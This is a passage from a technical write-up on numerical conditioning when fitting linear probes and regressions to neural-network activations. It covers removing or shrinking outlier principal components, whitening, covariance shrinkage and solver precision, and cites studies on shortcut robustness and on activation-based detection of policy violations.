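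PC1 can be removed whatever direction it points in. Let v be its unit vector and X the centred activation matrix. The position of each token along PC1 is t = Xv, and

$$X = X_{\text{rest}} + t\,v^\top .$$

The columns of $X_{\text{rest}}$ are uncorrelated with t, so the regression splits into two that can be fitted separately. One uses only t as a predictor, and the other uses $X_{\text{rest}}$, whose covariance matrix has nonzero eigenvalues $\lambda_2$ to $\lambda_d$. In the example, the condition number of the second regression is 1.9/0.1 = 19, with or without the rotation.

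A projected matrix has one direction with no variance at all, so a plain Cholesky solve will probably fail on it. An alternative is to shrink PC1 instead of removing it:

$$x' = x - (1-s)\,(v^\top x)\,v, \qquad s = \sqrt{\lambda_2/\lambda_1}.$$

PC1 then has the same variance as the next direction, and the step loses no information because it is invertible. Applying the same formula to coefficients fitted to x′ converts them back to raw units.

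Finding the top direction $v$ takes little compute. Power iteration starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, and each step multiplies the error in the direction by about $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ or less. In Llama-3.1-8B, where PC1 has 96.6% of the variance, this ratio is at most 0.035, so ten steps are more than enough.

The direction has to be accurate. An error of a thousandth of a radian leaves a millionth of c's variance, or 1, which equals the variance of a. A direction estimated on one set of texts may therefore be too inaccurate for another. Removing one direction may also not be enough. Coordinates that spike together share one large eigenvalue, but outliers that vary independently each need a separate removal.

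### Deleting outliers outright

Deleting PC1, or the outlier coordinate itself, is simpler than fitting it separately, but it discards anything the outlier encodes. If the target is a + b + c/1,000, where c is the outlier coordinate, deleting c makes the problem well-conditioned and limits the regression to explaining at most 79% of the variance.

Removing outlier dimensions from a real model's activations can discard information that a task needs. Rudman and colleagues found that a single high-variance coordinate of a fine-tuned GPT-2 classified film reviews almost as well as the whole model. Zeroing the last-layer outliers also substantially reduced the accuracy of several language models. The massive activations in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, however, are nearly constant, so removing them from a regression's input should lose little.

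The top directions of other networks can also be informative. Kutluozen and colleagues predicted an image model's activations from the positions of the figures in a scene. In the trained model, 17 principal components contained 90% of the predictable variance, compared with 55 to 59 in copies with random weights. The model has no reported outlier dimensions, so this result is only a reason to check before deleting high-variance directions. For a particular target, one can check by fitting with and without the outlier and comparing the errors on held-out data.

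### Whitening

Whitening rotates the centred data onto its principal components and divides each one by its standard deviation:

$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2}\,V^\top (x-\mu),$$

where the columns of V are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and Λ contains the eigenvalues. Every direction then has variance 1, and the condition number is 1 before and after any rotation. The costs are a full eigendecomposition, which takes a small multiple of d³ operations (d³ is about 70 billion for 4,096 coordinates), and a d-by-d matrix to store and apply.

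Rescaling or whitening the activations does not change the predictions of plain least squares solved exactly, because those predictions do not depend on the choice of coordinates. Whitening does change the result when the fit includes a penalty, or when a classifier can separate its training data in many ways.

With a ridge penalty δ, the whitened solution is

$$w = \frac{1}{1+\delta}\;\frac{Z^\top y}{n},$$

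where Z has the whitened tokens as rows. This is the unpenalised solution multiplied by a constant. The penalty therefore no longer favours outlier directions, but it also no longer restrains noisy ones more than others. Suppose the target depends only on a + b, so that the fitted coefficient along a − b is pure noise. On raw data, a penalty of 1 keeps 66% of the useful coefficient and 9% of the noisy one. On whitened data it keeps 50% of each.

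### Whitening against shortcuts

Equalising the variance of all directions can help a classifier when a high-variance direction correlates with the label only in the training data. Holstege and colleagues began by testing whitening on artificial data in which a "core" coordinate is near 1 in one class and near −1 in the other. A "spurious" coordinate is five times as large and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. The remaining coordinates are noise.

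The classifier relied heavily on the spurious coordinate without whitening. After whitening, it was almost always right on the test data when there were more training examples than noise coordinates. With fewer examples, accuracy was lower but still well above what it was without whitening.

Holstege and colleagues derive the coefficients for that last case. With balanced classes, the maximum-margin classifier on whitened data scores every training example exactly 1 or −1, and is the same as the minimum-norm least-squares fit to the labels. In a large sample with their settings, the core coordinate has a coefficient of about 0.97, while the spurious coordinate adds or subtracts only about 0.02. Making the spurious coordinate larger does not change its contribution, because its coefficient shrinks in proportion.

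They then tested three standard benchmarks in which a shortcut works for most training examples. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and about 95% of the training images of each kind show the expected background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land. In CelebA, the task is to detect blond hair, which is far more common among the women in the dataset than among the men. In MultiNLI, a language test also used in the BERT ablations, negation words are a clue to one of the answers.

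Holstege and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the last-layer activations of a network already fine-tuned for the task, using ResNet-50 for the two image benchmarks and BERT for MultiNLI. They tuned the ridge penalty separately for raw, standardised and whitened activations. Their main measure was worst-group accuracy, the probe's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut.

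On Waterbirds, whitened activations gave a worst-group accuracy 13.5 percentage points above raw ones and 23.6 points above standardised ones, so standardising did about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Whitening also beat both alternatives on CelebA, but the differences on MultiNLI were not statistically significant. The pattern was similar with newer networks, except that standardising did about as well as whitening on CelebA.

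Holstege and colleagues attribute whitening's advantage over standardising to the correlations that standardising leaves in place. Classifiers trained on raw activations depended mostly on high-variance directions. With standardised activations they did so less, and with whitened activations least. This pattern does not explain why standardising did worse than no preprocessing on Waterbirds, which suggests that reliance on high-variance directions is only part of what determines worst-group accuracy. In MultiNLI, the shortcut may not lie along a high-variance direction.

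Whitening helped less when combined with methods designed to resist shortcuts. It improved two of three such methods on Waterbirds, had no clear effect in most other cases, and lowered the worst-group accuracy of one method on MultiNLI by 0.8 points. None of these experiments used the middle layers of a large language model, where the outliers are much larger, so they support whitening against shortcuts but not for outlier dimensions in general.

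### Estimating the covariance

Whitening divides by the square roots of the eigenvalues, including the smallest, which are the hardest to estimate. Even if the true covariance matrix were the identity, a sample of $n = 10{,}000$ independent tokens with $d = 4{,}096$ coordinates would give eigenvalues from about 0.13 to 2.7. These limits are $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$, a standard result of random-matrix theory. As the number of tokens falls towards the number of coordinates, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero and whitening inflates its direction without limit.

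Holstege and colleagues saw this in their artificial data, where whitening with the ordinary covariance matrix did badly when there were as many noise coordinates as examples. They therefore used the nonlinear shrinkage estimate of Ledoit and Wolf (2020), which keeps the eigenvectors and adjusts each eigenvalue separately. Shrinkage made less difference on the real benchmarks. Results on the two image tasks were better on average, but not significantly. Results on MultiNLI, which has many more examples than coordinates, were nearly identical.

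A simpler correction is to add a constant to every eigenvalue before taking the square root. Adding 0.1 in the three-coordinate example gives the whitened directions variances of about 1, 0.95 and 0.5. The condition number is then 2, compared with 1 under full whitening, and the lowest-variance direction has half the weight.

### What whitening amplifies

*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) measures how whitening redistributes the length of a hidden state, using 5,000 photographs and CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in a shared space. In the version studied most closely, the vectors have 768 coordinates, and the 95 strongest directions hold 66% of the average squared length before whitening and 12% after. The 12% would be the same for any model with 768 coordinates, because whitening gives every direction equal variance and 95 is 12%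 of 768. The other 673 directions, which each vary little in the raw vectors, hold the remaining 88% after whitening.

Whether this is harmful depends on what the weak directions contain. For detecting unusual images, they contained all the useful information. With a smaller CLIP model, the squared length of the whitened vector separated unusual images from ordinary reference photographs with an AUC of 0.895. The weak directions alone gave 0.896, and the strong ones alone gave 0.414, which is worse than guessing.

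The best evidence from language models points the other way. Rachmil, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, whitened the last token's hidden state using examples in which a model followed a set of rules, and flagged a response as a violation if its whitened vector was too long. They kept only the 15 strongest principal components. They compared this with Mahalanobis distance, which is equivalent to the length of the whitened vector with all the components kept:

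| Model | F1, 15 components | F1, Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2 | 67.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.3 | 65.8 |

F1 combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that are correct. Keeping between 10 and 50 components gave Llama an F1 of 72.4 to 76.7, so the result depended little on the exact cutoff.

The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Ahnouch and Elaachak estimated the covariance of 512-coordinate vectors from 2,500 images. Rachmil and colleagues had at most 80 examples per category of rules, for hidden states of several thousand coordinates. With so few examples, most eigenvalues of the estimated covariance are exactly zero, and the smallest nonzero ones are unreliable. Both studies concern detection, not regression, but whitening divides by the same eigenvalues in either case.

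Kutluozen and colleagues whitened the top k components of an image model's activations and measured the share of their variance that is linearly predictable from the positions of the figures. The share was 0.17 or 0.19 at k = 32, depending on which activations they used, and fell below 0.04 at 256 components and to 0.01 at all 768. This is weaker evidence against whitening than it seems because, as they point out, the score falls with k for any representation. Unlike an ordinary probe, the regression predicts the activations from the positions. The 12 positions can account for at most 12 whitened dimensions, so the score cannot exceed 12/768, or 0.016, when all the components are kept.

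The information is still concentrated in a few components. A share of 0.17 over 32 components amounts to about 5.4 dimensions, nearly half of the possible 12. Whitening all 768 components gives the other 736 the same weight as these 32, so a probe trained on few labelled examples has 736 more directions in which to fit noise.

### Float64 and orthogonal solvers

Higher precision and better algorithms reduce the numerical error caused by the data's high condition number without changing the condition number itself. In float64, a condition number of 10 million causes a loss of about 7 of the roughly 16 available digits. Float64 needs little extra memory if one stores only $X^\top X$, but many GPUs are much slower in float64 than in float32.

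For orthogonal solvers such as QR, *Spectral Condition Numbers of Orthogonal Projections and Full Rank Linear Least Squares Residuals* (2010) notes that rounding errors have roughly the same relative size in every column. An oversized column therefore has proportionally larger errors but does not spread them to the other columns, much as in Demmel's result for Cholesky. In the example, the condition number that matters for QR is therefore closer to the standardised 4.4 than to the raw 3,162. The paper also points out that equalising the columns changes another term in the least-squares error bound, so a lower condition number does not always give a better bound.

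These remedies are enough for an unpenalised regression solved directly. They do not speed up gradient descent, stop a ridge penalty from favouring c, or restore digits that the activations lost to earlier rounding.

### A practical procedure

For a probe or a layer-to-layer map, the following order tries the cheap remedies first.

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets by text, so that tokens from the same text stay together. Convert the activations to float64, or at least add up $X^\top X$ in float64.
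2. Print the lengths of the hidden states and look for tokens far above the median. If the fit does not need them, drop them here and wherever the map will be used.
3. Subtract the training means, then print the variance of every coordinate and the eigenvalues of both the covariance and the correlation matrix.
4. If a few variances are huge and the correlation matrix has no dominant eigenvalue, standardise. In the three-coordinate example, the variances are 1, 1 and 1,000,000 and the correlation matrix has eigenvalues 1.9, 1 and 0.1.
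5. If the correlation matrix still has one or a few dominant eigenvalues, shrink those directions or fit them separately. After the rotation, the three variances are nearly equal and the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 3, 0.000006 and 0.0000003.
6. If the trouble is a tail of very small eigenvalues instead, add a ridge penalty or keep only the stronger components. Whitening is worth trying when a shortcut is likely and there are many more examples than coordinates, preferably with a shrunken covariance estimate.
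7. Choose the penalty on the validation set from a wide range. Holstege and colleagues tried 24 values from 0.00001 to 5,000,000. If the final fit adds the validation examples to the training set, multiply the penalty by the old number of examples divided by the new one, as Gao and colleagues do for a loss averaged over examples.
8. Convert the coefficients back to raw units and measure the error on the test set, separately for any group of examples in which a shortcut would fail.
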